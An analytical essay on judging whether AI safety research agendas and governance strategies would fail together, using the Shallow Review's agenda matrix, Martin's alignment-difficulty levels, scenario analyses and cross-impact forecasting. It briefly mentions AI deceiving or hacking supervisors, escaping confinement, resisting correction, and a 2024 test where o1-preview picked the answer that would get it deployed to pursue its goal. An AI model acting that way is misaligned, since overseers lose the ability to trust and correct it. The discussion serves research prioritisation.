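Krakovna found that few groups were assuming medium similarity, less common algorithms such as evolution strategies, or modular systems. She thought research on side effects needed more abstraction, starting with a definition of a side effect, whereas research on reward hacking was already abstract and needed more experiments. She also wanted both more explicit and more data-based approaches to various problems. She suggested that grantmakers might widen the range of research by holding a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter.

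Her axes suit the study of correlated failure because an agenda is likely to fail if its assumptions are false. Two agendas with opposite assumptions are therefore less likely to fail together. But she gives no scores or weights. A rule to cover every reasonable assumption gives the same weight to an assumption with a 2% chance of being true as to one with a 40% chance, so the results depend heavily on which assumptions count as reasonable.

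### The Shallow Review as a matrix

Arb Research produces the *Shallow Review* every year. The 2025 edition lists about 800 links to papers, posts and other work, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025, under 69 research agendas. This counts iterative alignment, the usual industry practice of adjusting models according to their outputs, as one agenda. An agenda is a loose grouping of work with similar methods or aims, or by the same people.

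For each agenda, the reviewers give their best guess about which of 13 problems it would affect if it succeeded. They spent about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the subjects. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft, and the reviewers asked another 50 researchers to quickly check their own areas.

Entries also have two fields that Arb Research took from a scheme by the researcher Richard Ngo. "General approach" is the kind of work involved, which can be engineering (improving a model's outputs by trial and error), behavioural (studying how outputs depend on inputs), cognitive (trying to understand the algorithms inside a model), or maths and philosophy (supplying concepts for the other three). "Target case" is the difficulty of the version of alignment that the agenda is meant to help with. In the easiest case, a model's written reasoning is faithful to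 its real reasoning, and deceiving people at the first attempt is hard. In the worst case, power-seeking is common and models can deceive people without practice. The pessimistic case lies in between. Arb Research calls the easiest case "optimistic" in its definitions but "average" in the entries. For example, the entry *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), which covers classifiers and monitors that block harmful behaviour while a model is in use, lists its approach as engineering and its target case as average.

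The problems come from a list that David "davidad" Dalrymple published in August 2023. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, defines each problem and gives the number of agendas linked to it. The table below keeps that page's order and uses the individual entries to split each total by target case. "Mixed" includes one agenda whose target case is listed as "varies".

| Problem | Agendas | Average | Pessimistic | Worst | Mixed |
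| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) is anti-natural | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals misgeneralise in new situations | 29 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Instrumental convergence: different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
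| Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Humans cannot negotiate over values with a superintelligence as full parties | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
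| Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A confined AI system might escape | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair and sane | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Of the 128 links between agendas and problems, 79 (about 62%) go to three problems: specifying human values, goals that misgeneralise, and deception of human supervisors. Ten agendas have no links. Of the other 59, 51 address at least one of these three problems.

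The columns with the fewest links concern "pivotal processes", which are actions big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. No agenda is linked to the problem that such actions may need plans too complex for people to check. Only one, Scientist AI, is linked to the problem that these actions may need dangerous capabilities.

The zero is at least partly a result of how the reviewers linked agendas to problems. One agenda, extracting latent knowledge, tries to read what a model knows from its internal activity, and its entry says this could help when a task is too difficult for people to verify directly. That is very close to the definition of the problem with no agendas, but the reviewers linked the agenda only to deception of human supervisors.

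Of the agendas, 20 target the average case, 19 the pessimistic case, 18 the worst case and 12 a mixture. None of the average-case agendas is linked to corrigibility or instrumental convergence. This is expected, because both problems are about systems that resist control in pursuit of their goals, and average-case work mostly assumes that such systems won't arise. The three crowded problems are linked to agendas from every target case.

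### Why crowding is not correlated failure

Dung and Mai's table also has a crowded column for dangerous generalisation, where each cross marks a technique that the problem threatens. The review's column for misgeneralising goals instead marks 29 agendas that try to solve the problem. It does not show whether those agendas would fail together.

The review's table shows which of the 13 problems each research agenda might address, but it doesn't measure correlation among the agendas. Each link between an agenda and a problem is a guess about what the agenda would achieve if it succeeded, not about how likely it is to fail. The problems also aren't scenarios, since they could all be real at once.

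One can still calculate score correlations as for Dung and Mai's table, counting each link as 1 and each blank as 0. The results for five pairs show how misleading it would be to treat score correlations as failure correlations.

| Pair of agendas | Shared problems | Problems linked to either | Score correlation | Target cases |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Agent foundations and tiling agents | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Worst, worst |
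| RL safety and sparse coding | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Pessimistic, average |
| Data quality and debate | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Average, worst |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring and extracting latent knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0.53 | Average, worst |
| Model specs and weak-to-strong generalisation | 0 | 2 | −0.08 | Average, average |

The correlation of 1 between agent foundations and tiling agents is plausible. Agent foundations is the search for mathematical accounts of what agents are and what it would mean for them to be aligned. Work on tiling agents concerns how a system could modify itself without losing its goals. Both depend on such theory applying to real AI systems, and both entries list the researcher Abram Demski.

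RL safety and sparse coding have the same correlation but little else in common. RL safety tries to make reinforcement learning safe even when developers specify the objective badly. Sparse coding breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. If those features did not reflect how models work, sparse coding would fail, but a better training objective might still succeed.

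Data-quality research and debate both address how to specify values and how to keep models from deceiving human supervisors, but they make nearly opposite assumptions about whether supervisors can judge a model's outputs unaided. Data-quality work tries to get a cleaner signal from the people who rate outputs, which helps only if they can judge them, while debate is for cases where they need help. If models become too capable for people to judge without help, data-quality work loses most of its value and debate becomes more important.

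The same thing happens with chain-of-thought monitoring, where a person or an AI reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. According to the entry, this depends on the reasoning staying faithful. Extracting latent knowledge should work even if what the model writes is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reasoning is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that monitoring fails 10% of the time when it is faithful and 90% when it isn't. Suppose also that extracting latent knowledge fails half the time in both cases. The two then fail together 25% of the time, as they would if their failures were independent, although their score correlation is 0.53.

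Model specs and weak-to-strong generalisation show the opposite error. The model-specs agenda is the closest in the review to RLAIF, because it trains models to follow written principles, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows in Dung and Mai's table. But the review links model specs only to specifying values, and weak-to-strong generalisation only to the hacking of software supervisors. Their correlation is therefore −0.08, even though they would plausibly fail together. This is the lowest value possible for two agendas with one link each, because the eleven problems that neither addresses count as agreement.

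Clustering the whole table would group many dissimilar agendas together. Of the 59 agendas with any links, 44 have the same row as at least one other. The largest such group has seven agendas, all linked only to the specification of values. It includes writing constitutions for models, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and designing systems that settle for a good enough result instead of maximising. A clustering program would treat these as identical. Arb Research tried organising the agendas by automated clustering, found that it "wasn't very good", and kept a taxonomy made by hand.

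The difficulty of alignment is a real scenario variable, so correlation can be calculated from the case each agenda targets, but the result depends on how one reads the agenda's single label. If an agenda scores 1 in its own case and 0 in the other two, an average-case and a pessimistic-case agenda have a correlation of −0.5. If each agenda also scores 1 in every easier case, because a method that can cope with the pessimistic case should usually work in the average case too, the correlation becomes +0.5. Neither reading is entirely right, since a method built for harder cases may be too expensive or arrive too late to help in an easy one.

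### Assumptions behind the largest agenda

Iterative alignment is by far the largest agenda. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it "in some sense". It has no links to any problem, so its row is blank and its correlation with every other agenda is undefined.

However, the entry lists many assumptions, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, that models don't develop separate goals during training, that deceiving people at the first attempt is hard, and that training for good behaviour also removes bad behaviour. The review divides iterative alignment into six types of work, and its web pages on two of them, *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time* (2025), repeat the same list. If the assumptions are false, all six may fail at once. Dung and Mai similarly find that RLHF and related techniques share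 nearly all their failure conditions. Arb Research cites their paper as a criticism of iterative alignment.

The repeated list probably exaggerates how similar the six are. Inoculation prompting asks a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not learn to misbehave more widely. Researchers who do this are clearly worried about bad generalisation. The second page is about steering, which alters a model's internal activity or output probabilities without changing its weights, so an assumption about what tuning achieves hardly applies. The reviewers seem to have written one list for the whole agenda rather than studying what each type of work needs to be true.

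Some other blank rows look like missing data. AI control, which develops ways to get useful work from models that may be trying to sabotage it, has no links, though it surely bears on whether a system can hack its software supervisors or escape. Lie detectors have no links either, though they bear on whether a system can fool its human supervisors. Counting these blanks as zeros would treat missing data as evidence that the agendas address none of the problems.

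### How rows, columns and weights affect the counts

The counts give every agenda the same weight, whatever its size. Instrumental convergence and the escape of a confined system each have eight agendas, but the review's staffing estimates add up to between 29 and 85 full-time equivalents for instrumental convergence and at least 291 for escape. Most of the escape total comes from safeguards and red-teaming, which have 100 or more each. These sums count researchers who work on several agendas more than once, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

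Splitting an agenda also changes the counts. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same two problems, target case, staffing estimate and ten names. Treating them as separate agendas adds two links to crowded columns and creates a perfectly correlated pair. The reviewers say they split and merged many agendas as they worked, so this is unlikely to be the only case.

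The choice of columns matters more. Arb Research calls the problems "noncanonical" and says each is a challenge or assumption in one view of the field, which it labels "orthodox". Dalrymple's list was originally titled *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. The review lists him under Guaranteed-Safe AI, an agenda that seeks mathematical guarantees about what a system will do. That agenda has five links, tied for the most. An agenda is likely to score well on a list of problems that one of its leading advocates drew up, though this doesn't make the links wrong.

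The other three agendas with five links are small and question the orthodox view. One of them, "aligning to context", would align AI with the roles and practices of human institutions rather than with a separate set of goals. Its advocates argue that many classical alignment problems come from a mistaken idea of what human values are, so if they are right, several problems disappear together. The review estimates that five people work on it. Because links are assigned as if each agenda succeeds, an agenda with a sweeping theory gets more of them than one that reliably solves a single problem.

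Arb Research also leaves out policy, strategy, misuse, security and most work on restraining AI capabilities, which makes some columns look emptier than they are. For example, only three agendas address the danger that somebody else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first: defences against poisoned training data, safeguards for models with public weights, and a search for alignment methods that also improve capabilities. The obvious responses to that danger are laws, treaties and export controls, which the table excludes, so the low count does not show that the problem is neglected. Early or unpublished technical ideas are also under-represented, because the reviewers relied on public information and say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems".

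### Errors in the entries

In the comments on *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2024*, the researcher behind the "Altair agent foundations" entry rejected its link to the problem of negotiating over values with a superintelligence. The researcher also said the work wasn't intended to "solve" most of the listed problems, but to understand them well enough for others to avoid, postpone or solve them. The 2025 entry for agent foundations, which covers the same group, omits the disputed link. That problem's column has only three agendas, so a fourth would have raised its total by a third.

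A more worrying complaint concerned the 2025 entry for "Neglected Approaches", the search by the company AE Studio for methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. Someone from AE Studio reported that the three outputs in the entry had working links but apparently invented titles. The only criticism listed did not seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder. AE Studio suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the criticism, and did not know how many other entries had the same fault. Arb Research did use language models to extract details from papers, pre-sort them into agendas and format the final text, though it says it gave them one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. It promised to correct mistakes that readers pointed out, but the copy of the review on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the same forum posts, still has the disputed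 titles.

Invented titles show that an entry could get through checking without anybody comparing it with its sources. They don't by themselves make the links to problems wrong, because the reviewers assigned those separately. A few such mistakes would matter little for the large totals, since the column for misgeneralising goals would still have 24 agendas if five were removed. But they would change the small totals substantially. The AE Studio entry, for example, is one of only three under "someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first".

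## Techniques and plans scored by the difficulty of alignment and by political will

The *Shallow Review* sorts research agendas by three rough degrees of alignment difficulty. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) uses ten levels and names the technique that would be sufficient at each. The scale builds on a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic, who described possibilities ranging from very easy to impossible. A technique is sufficient if it can align AI systems powerful enough to reduce the overall risk from dangerous AI, for instance by automating safety research or improving cyberdefence.

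| Level | What is enough | What the world is like |
| - | - | - |
| 1 | Nothing special | Models follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | RLHF | Careful human feedback covers the difficult cases |
| 3 | RLAIF | Human feedback needs AI feedback to fill its gaps |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | Models learn to deceive human raters, but better-than-human supervision of their behaviour prevents it |
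| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | As level 4, but AI systems must help to improve the supervision |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Even perfect feedback on behaviour leaves deception in place, so overseers must look inside the model |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems | Models defeat oversight, but researchers can still contain and study them |
| 8 | Theoretical research | Dangerous behaviour appears too suddenly for safe experiments |
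| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Nobody can align a deep learning system |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

The levels rise in difficulty but are not evenly spaced. Martin sees a big jump between levels 5 and 6 and another between 7 and 8, where the scale assumes a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in a system's abilities that makes earlier techniques useless.

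These levels suit the columns of a matrix better than the review's 13 problems do, because only one level can be true of a given kind of AI system. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), suggests that the level can differ between kinds, since RLAIF might be enough for a language model but not for an equally capable system built on deep reinforcement learning.

### Nested failures

Martin orders the techniques so that each solves every problem the previous ones solve, and more. A technique that works at level 6 therefore also works at levels 1 to 5, and wherever a technique fails, all the weaker ones fail too.

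Suppose each level has a probability of 0.1. RLAIF fails at levels 4 to 10, with probability 0.7, and oversight with interpretability fails at levels 7 to 10, with probability 0.4. Both fail together with probability 0.4, compared with 0.28 if their failures were independent. The failure correlation is about +0.53, and the score correlation is the same because every score is 0 or 1. A funder who already backs oversight with interpretability gains no protection from adding RLAIF.

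Equal weights are only a convenience. The follow-up draws four example curves for the probability of each level, without choosing one. The first, which it associates with many AI companies, peaks at the easy levels. The second, associated with some companies and many evaluation and safety organisations, is more spread out. The third, associated with many supporters of a pause, puts most of the probability on very hard or impossible alignment. The fourth has two peaks, one easy and one hard. Among the middle levels, the follow-up ranks the problems of levels 4 and 5 as most likely, followed by those of level 6 and then level 7.

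The next table uses invented weights that roughly follow three of these views.

| View | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–6 | Levels 7–10 | RLAIF fails | Oversight with interpretability fails, and so both fail | Both fail if independent |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Optimistic | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Pessimistic | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
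| Two peaks | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The optimist makes the largest proportional error by assuming independence. For the optimist, joint failure is more than three times as likely as independence predicts, compared with 1.1 times for the pessimist, even though the failure correlation is +0.51 in both cases. When the probability distribution has two peaks, the stronger technique is only slightly safer than the weaker one, because few of the possible worlds lie between them.

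Experiments could shift these weights, but their results are hard to place on the scale. In 2024, Apollo Research instructed OpenAI's o1-preview model to pursue a given goal above everything else. The model picked the answer that would get it deployed, reasoning that it could then work towards its goal. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* finds features of both level 4 and level 6 in this behaviour. The paper treats the result as limited evidence, because the testers had constructed the situation and left out many ordinary safeguards.

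There are still two reasons to fund a weaker technique when failures are nested. First, it may be a component of the stronger one rather than a substitute for it, as when scalable oversight uses AI systems trained with RLHF. Second, the stronger technique may not be ready in time. If researchers have only an even chance of finishing oversight with interpretability, it fails with probability 0.7 under equal weights, the same as RLAIF. Having both reduces the probability of failure to 0.55, because RLAIF still covers levels 1 to 3. The second reason is strong because the follow-up predicts that progress will take much more resources at higher levels, and that checking whether a technique has worked will take more too.

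### Whether real techniques are nested

The nesting comes mostly from how the scale defines its columns. Level 6 is defined as the world where oversight with interpretability is enough and weaker techniques aren't, so the table had to show this pattern. One commenter on the post objected to describing reality by the solutions that would work in it, comparing this to classifying diseases by how hard they are to cure before anyone understands them. Martin agreed that the scale is more useful for orienting people in governance and strategy than as a scientific classification. But it might correspond to something measurable, such as how much AI systems work against their overseers.

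Dung and Mai's table contradicts the order near the bottom of Martin's scale. In the table, RLHF fails under five conditions, and RLAIF fails under the same five plus collusion. These failures are also nested, but they make RLHF the safer technique, whereas on Martin's scale RLAIF replaces RLHF.

Another commenter wanted to reorder the same levels for a different reason. The commenter argued that RLHF selects directly for deception, because it rewards a model for whatever looks good to the rater, while prompting does not. On this view, prompting is the safest of the first three options and RLAIF the most dangerous. Martin agreed that RLHF is worse than prompting if models become deceptive by default, but thought it better in an easy world, because careful feedback gets rid of cruder mistakes. If Martin is right, the two techniques fail in different worlds, and their failures are not nested.

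A technique for the hardest levels may fail at easier ones. One commenter assumed that any method sound enough for a superintelligence would work on weaker systems. Martin thought this plausible for some methods but gave a deliberately unrealistic counterexample. A way of loading the full range of human values into a superintelligence might not help with overseeing a weaker system that can't represent those values.

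Whether techniques for hard worlds also work in easier ones can make a large difference to the calculation. Suppose, with equal weights again, that a technique based on theory works only at levels 7 to 9. It fails with probability 0.7, the same as RLAIF. But both it and oversight with interpretability fail only at level 10, so their probability of joint failure is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for RLAIF and oversight with interpretability, and their failure correlation is −0.80. Two techniques with the same overall reliability can therefore be the best and the worst possible ones to pair with a third.

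People can also disagree about which column a scenario belongs in before they score any technique. A commenter described a future in which alignment techniques work well even on systems far beyond human ability, but around 2100 it becomes clear that powerful systems are not doing what people want and nobody can withdraw them. The commenter put this at level 8 or above because alignment turns out to be very hard. Martin put it at level 2 because the systems follow a reasonable approximation of human wishes for a long time and people would have a chance to notice the problem.

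Stephen McAleese proposed two axes instead of one: how difficult a task AI must perform to reduce the risk, and how complex the feedback must be to make it perform that task as intended. The follow-up rejects this because people who think one is hard usually think the other is too. But this is a correlation between opinions, and the world could still require a hard task that simple feedback is enough to teach. A scale with one axis has no column for that case.

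### Techniques that do harm where they are not enough

Martin argues that some strategies that are necessary if alignment is easy are dangerous if it is hard and could, at the extreme, cause the catastrophe. RLHF, for example, makes models more useful, which gives companies more reason to build and sell them and so speeds up capabilities. If RLHF isn't enough to align the models, it also hides the problem by making them look safer than they are.

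A matrix of failure probabilities can't show this, because a technique that does nothing and one that makes matters worse both score 1. The score has to be the change in the probability of catastrophe compared with not using the technique. Suppose that more work on RLAIF lowers this probability by 10 percentage points at levels 1 to 3 and raises it by 4 points at every other level. Whether the work should happen then depends on the weights given to the levels. With the weights in the earlier table, the optimist expects a reduction of 5.8 points and the pessimist expects an increase of 2.6. With equal weights, the expected reduction is only 0.2 points.

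Olah suggested that researchers should push slightly beyond current techniques, since this helps in some scenarios and might not happen otherwise. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that this may be wrong for anyone who thinks alignment is most likely at the hard levels. Companies will probably perfect the easy techniques anyway to make their products useful, so extra work on them may mainly conceal failures. The case for such work is stronger if nobody else would do it or if harder techniques depend on it. Martin also concludes that uncertainty about the difficulty level weakens the claim that research on RLAIF does net harm.

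When strategies help in some scenarios and do harm in others, a negative correlation between two of them can mean that they cancel each other out. For example, one strategy might be to push ahead with AI trained on feedback, and the other to slow development. If alignment is easy, a slowdown that only partly succeeds can do harm, because careful developers lose a lead they could have used to build defences against other people's AI. The entries below are invented changes in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points.

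| Strategy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
| - | - | - |
| Push ahead | −10 | +10 |
| Slow down | +10 | −10 |
| Both, if the effects add up | 0 | 0 |

The score correlation is −1, which would make the pair look ideal if the strategies were redundant protections. Here, funding both leaves the risk unchanged. If each strategy raised the risk by only 4 points in its bad world, funding both would lower the risk by 6 points in either world. The correlation is −1 in both cases, so the funder also has to know how large the harms are.

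### Strategies scored by difficulty and time

A strategy's value also depends on time. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), by Martin and colleagues, compares three strategies by alignment difficulty and by the time left until AI can fully replace a remote worker.

- Cooperative development relies on national and international regulation, with trustworthy developers using their lead to build and spread defensive technology.
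- Strategic advantage means that the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI companies and races to a dominant position.
- A global moratorium slows or stops the development of the most advanced AI to buy time.

In the analysis, cooperative development is the preferred strategy at every level of difficulty if AI is more than 20 years away. If AI is less than five years away, the preferred strategy is strategic advantage when alignment is easy, and either strategic advantage or a moratorium when it is moderately hard. A moratorium is preferred if alignment is very hard, unless there is a lot of time. It can also be the best choice if alignment is easy but AI is only a couple of years away, because it reduces misuse and conflict between states.

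These preferences assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference among them, but the analysis rates cooperative development as the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium as the hardest. It gives the preferred strategy for each combination, but not how much better that strategy is. One critic argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because misalignment would do so much more harm than delay. One of its authors accepted that weighing all the scenarios together would make a moratorium look better than the table does. But a failed attempt at one could be just as harmful if somebody else then built a misaligned system that an earlier defence would have stopped.

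Being able to change strategy matters when nobody knows which column describes the real world. According to the analysis, governments could move from cooperative development to either a race or a moratorium. Leaving a race is much harder, because the race destroys the trust that cooperation needs. Moving from a moratorium to cooperative development may be feasible, but chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so AI could then advance very quickly. The scores in separate columns therefore understate the value of cooperative development, provided that governments recognise in time which world they are in.

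### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Scenarios can also be defined by the political response, as in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide and eventually halt it, perhaps for decades. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI globally. In "Light-Touch", private development continues with little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to interfere with rival projects.

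| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher, who openly favour a halt, assigned the ratings themselves. They rate a halt at least as good as every alternative for each of the four risks, so no weighting of the risks would rank another scenario above it.

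However, the ratings are for a halt that has already succeeded, and the difficulty of achieving one appears only in a separate list of drawbacks. Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025 that there was not enough political will for a halt. They therefore mainly ask governments to build the "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, before agreeing on whether to use it. They argue that the switch would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, although governments could abuse it.

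The four rows aren't redundant protections, because a country can't race for dominance and take part in a global halt at the same time. The correlation between those rows therefore doesn't show whether a funder is diversified. A funder can instead diversify the work that prepares for each scenario.

### Measures that recur across the scenarios

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions and match the most important ones to the scenarios. Some matter in all four, including how much computing power advanced AI will need, how to forecast its capabilities, how to respond to an emergency and how to protect the secrets behind its algorithms. Others matter mainly in one scenario, such as which computers governments need to monitor after a halt begins, or how a US National Project could recognise that its strategy is too dangerous.

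Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) similarly find a variety of policies with a high return under three other arrangements: a non-proliferation regime, a verification system and an international monopoly on advanced AI. They consider it too early to say which arrangement is the most feasible, so policies that are useful under all three are a sensible place to start.

A question can matter in two scenarios for opposite reasons, though. Control over chips might help the United States stay ahead of China or help both countries enforce a halt. Security comes up in every scenario, but it may help in some and do harm in others. Better protection against theft helps in a national race and makes Light-Touch less dangerous. But Threat of Sabotage depends on security that is strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and weak enough for rival countries to see and sabotage each other's projects, so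 very strong security could remove the deterrent.

Some scenarios also depend on many things going right. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for a US National Project, from keeping its lead and avoiding war to preventing misalignment and a domestic seizure of power. If the project had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each one, it would have about a 21% chance of overcoming all seven. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* asks instead for a plan that still works if two of its three conditions fail. It calls Barnett and Scher's report the broadest published plan because the report considers how to reach a good outcome from several scenarios.

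A more recent plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, covers a single scenario with high political will. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in their introduction to a podcast interview, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway improvement by AI systems, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of alignment work. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the American government is made wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries must behave realistically. China agrees partly because it shares American worries about the speed of change and can't rule out an existential risk. The plan can therefore help fill in the column for high political will, but it offers little evidence about how much weight that column should have.

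That weight probably depends on how hard alignment is. Martin suggests that if alignment is very hard, thorough testing and interpretability could prove that it is and build the motivation to stop. Interpretability would then be valuable even at difficulty levels where it can't align anything. But according to the follow-up, interpretability and realistic simulations of deployment may give false reassurance at the hardest levels. Political will is therefore more likely in a hard world if these tools reveal the difficulty, but if they give false reassurance, there may be no alarm until it is too late for governments to act.

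## Cross-impact analysis: when the scenarios depend on one another

If governments are more likely to act when alignment is hard, an analyst can't treat political will and alignment difficulty as unrelated columns in a matrix. Cross-impact analysis is a forecasting method for events that depend on one another. Experts estimate how one event would change the probability of another, and the analyst uses their estimates to work out how likely each combination of events is. A funder needs these probabilities because two interventions with different weaknesses can still fail together if the conditions that defeat them tend to occur together.

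### How the method works

Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, dates cross-impact analysis to 1966, when he and Olaf Helmer asked whether people could base forecasts on how future events might interact. They first used it in Future, a promotional game for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to determine whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, and sometimes the best investment was in a different event that would make the desired one more likely.

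In 1968, Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program that played it many times and counted how often each event occurred. Later versions follow the same pattern:

1. The analyst lists the events, usually between 10 and 40. Anything missing from the list has no influence on the result.
2. Experts estimate the probability that each event will occur by a certain date.
3. For every pair, they estimate the new probability of one event if the other occurs.
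4. The analyst checks these answers against the initial probabilities.
5. A program picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it occurs, and adjusts the odds of the others. It continues until it has decided every event, then starts again. After many rounds, the frequency of an event or a combination is an estimate of its probability.

Gordon illustrates the fourth step with two events, n and m, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. In 100 imagined futures, n occurs in 50 and m in 60, so both occur in at least 10 and at most 50. The probability of n given m is therefore between 10/60 (about 0.17) and 50/60 (about 0.83). An expert who puts it at zero has to change either that answer or one of the initial probabilities. Gordon regards what experts learn from such corrections as one of the method's main benefits.

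This check assumes that experts considered the other events when they gave the initial probabilities. Some studies instead ask for the probability of each event if none of the others has occurred. Those figures can't serve as column weights until the program has adjusted them for the influences between events.

### Two interventions with no failure column in common

Suppose a rapid jump in AI capabilities has a probability of 0.3, and early deceptive alignment has a probability of 0.4 overall and 0.6 if there is a jump. The probability of early deceptive alignment without a jump must then be (0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.31. These invented numbers determine the probability of every combination of the two scenarios. Intervention A fails exactly when there is a jump, and intervention B fails exactly when there is early deceptive alignment.

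| Combination | Probability | A | B |
| - | - | - | - |
| Neither | 0.48 | Works | Works |
| Jump only | 0.12 | Fails | Works |
| Deception only | 0.22 | Works | Fails |
| Jump and deception | 0.18 | Fails | Fails |

A and B fail together with probability 0.18. Multiplying the two initial probabilities, as if the conditions were independent, gives only 0.12. The failure correlation is about +0.27, so the pair is slightly worse than an independent one. But the pair would look ideal in a matrix with one column for a jump and another for deception. Their rows would be exact opposites, with no shared failure column and a score correlation of −1, so anyone who assumed that exactly one column was true would conclude that A and B never fail together.

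Debate and representation engineering have this pattern in the capability and deception columns of Dung and Mai's table. How well they complement each other there depends on how often the two conditions occur together, which the table does not show.

If a jump has a probability of 0.3 and deception 0.4, the chance of joint failure could be anything from zero, if the two never coincide, to 0.3, if deception accompanies every jump. Narrowing this range requires a judgement about how likely the two are to occur together, which more careful estimates of their separate probabilities would not provide.

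Pairwise judgements, like pairwise covariances, do not determine the probability that three conditions all hold. Suppose a third intervention fails only if AI systems collude, which has probability 0.2, and that collusion coincides with a jump with probability 0.10 and with deception with probability 0.12. The probability that all three conditions hold, and all three interventions fail, could still be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. Gordon acknowledges that interactions among three or more events may be important, but asking about them would enormously increase the work. Pairs alone require 90 conditional estimates for ten events and 1,560 for 40.

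### Influence and conditional probability

Experts can easily give answers that make sense as claims about cause and effect but are impossible as probabilities. Gordon's own example, about the chemical industry, contains such a case. It gives a probability of 0.25 that companies do much of their chemical research on computers, and 0.20 that returns on conventional research decline. If returns decline, the probability of computer research rises to 0.50, presumably because companies look for alternatives. If computer research arrives, the probability of declining returns falls to 0.05.

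Each answer is plausible by itself and within Gordon's limits, but the first implies that both events occur with probability 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and the second implies 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. If event A raises the conditional probability of event B, then B must raise that of A by the same factor. Checking each answer separately against the limits does not catch the contradiction.

In an AI safety matrix, an expert might believe that early deception prevents a jump by making companies cautious, and also that a jump makes deception more likely. Both influences could exist, but calculating joint failure requires a single number for how often deception and a jump occur together. To resolve the conflict, an analyst could ask for that number directly, or add dates so that deception before a jump and deception after one are separate events.

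A related problem is that the simulation can understate how much one event affects another. When Gordon sets the probability of computer research to 1, the probability of declining returns falls from 0.20 to 0.13 rather than to the 0.05 that the experts gave. This is probably because the program picks events in random order. In about half the rounds, it determines whether returns decline before it reaches computer research, so the influence has no effect. The same test on the example above would put the probability of deception at 0.5 if the jump were certain, although the expert said 0.6. With only two events, calculating the combinations directly is safer.

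### Interventions that change the columns

Gordon also describes how an analyst can represent a policy in cross-impact analysis by changing the probability of an event, changing how strongly one event influences another, or adding a new event, and then run the program again. An ordinary matrix doesn't allow this. In cross-impact analysis, an intervention can therefore reduce risk by making a dangerous scenario less likely, even if it wouldn't help once that scenario occurred.

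Suppose limits on computing power reduce the probability of a jump from 0.3 to 0.1 and leave the conditional probabilities unchanged. The probability that A and B fail together then falls from 0.18 to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, a reduction of 0.12. An analyst who assumed independence would expect a fall from 0.12 to 0.04, a reduction of only 0.08, and would undervalue the limits. In a matrix with fixed columns, the limits might score badly under "jump" because they come too late to help in that world.

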